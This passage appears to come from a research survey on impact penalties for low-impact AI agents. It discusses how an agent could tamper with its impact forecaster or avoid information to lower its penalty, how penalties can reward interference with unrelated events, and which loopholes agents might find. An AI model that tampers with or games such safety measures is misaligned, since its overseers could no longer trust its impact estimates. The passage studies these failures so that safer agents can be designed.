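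Naiff and Goel think an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its impact estimates than with its reward signal. Tampering with the estimates removes a restriction on pursuing its real goals, while tampering with the reward may achieve nothing beyond a higher number. They found little research on this problem in low-impact agents.

An agent can also lower its score by avoiding information. Serving apricots had a TV of 0.4 for the agent that had studied the capricious voter, and 0 for an agent that hadn't. TV, KL divergence and W1 are all convex, so a less informed forecast gives the same or a lower score on average. An agent might therefore skip an investigation that would have shown it how to do the task more safely.

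If its probabilities are honest, though, an agent can use ignorance to hide only effects that would cancel out on average, not a rise in the average loss. If an action raises the average loss by 9 across everything the agent might have discovered, the uninformed forecast also shows a rise of 9, so W1 based on loss is at least 9.

Designers could keep the forecaster separate from the agent and prevent the agent from changing it. But a frozen forecaster would not learn about new dangers, and the agent might find actions that the forecaster misjudges. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes the agent's incentive to control a chosen part of the world by leaving effects through that part out of the objective. Designers could try treating the forecaster as such a part. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that the method also requires the protected part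 to be robust against unintended changes. An agent with no incentive to tamper with the forecaster could still damage it by accident.

### Doing nothing in a random world

A penalty should not give the agent a reason to interfere with events unrelated to its task. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues defined an interference incentive as a case where some other behaviour scores better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed. They proved that their method avoids this in deterministic worlds and listed the stochastic case as future work.

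In a random world, a divergence from Q meets this definition almost automatically, because doing nothing makes P equal to Q, which gives the lowest possible score. But the paper's appendix about the human who sometimes knocks over a vase sets a stricter condition, that doing nothing should be best for each random seed, and no divergence between P and Q can guarantee that.

No one seems to have met this stricter requirement for impact penalties yet. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction state as its baseline. In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues described the field as typically penalizing deviations from a baseline state or trajectory.

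Research on counterfactual harm has made more progress. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the standard method for computing counterfactuals, which is to infer the random influences from what happened, change the action, and predict the result with those influences held fixed. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this method to software that narrows down the answers an expert can choose from. It defines harm as a case where the expert would have been right without the software but is wrong with it.

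That setting has one expert, one answer and one clear kind of error. According to the textbook, such answers depend strongly on how the model represents randomness. An agent acting in the wider world would need a model of the randomness in everything it might affect.

There is also little evidence about how agents behave when they minimize a divergence directly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses W1 to score side effects in SafeLife, but trains its agent with an attainable utility penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley, whose scoring method it follows, say that designers should use the method only for testing, because agents trained on it would overfit to the test. Their advice makes sense for a benchmark, but as a result we can't learn from these experiments which loopholes an agent would find in a Wasserstein penalty.
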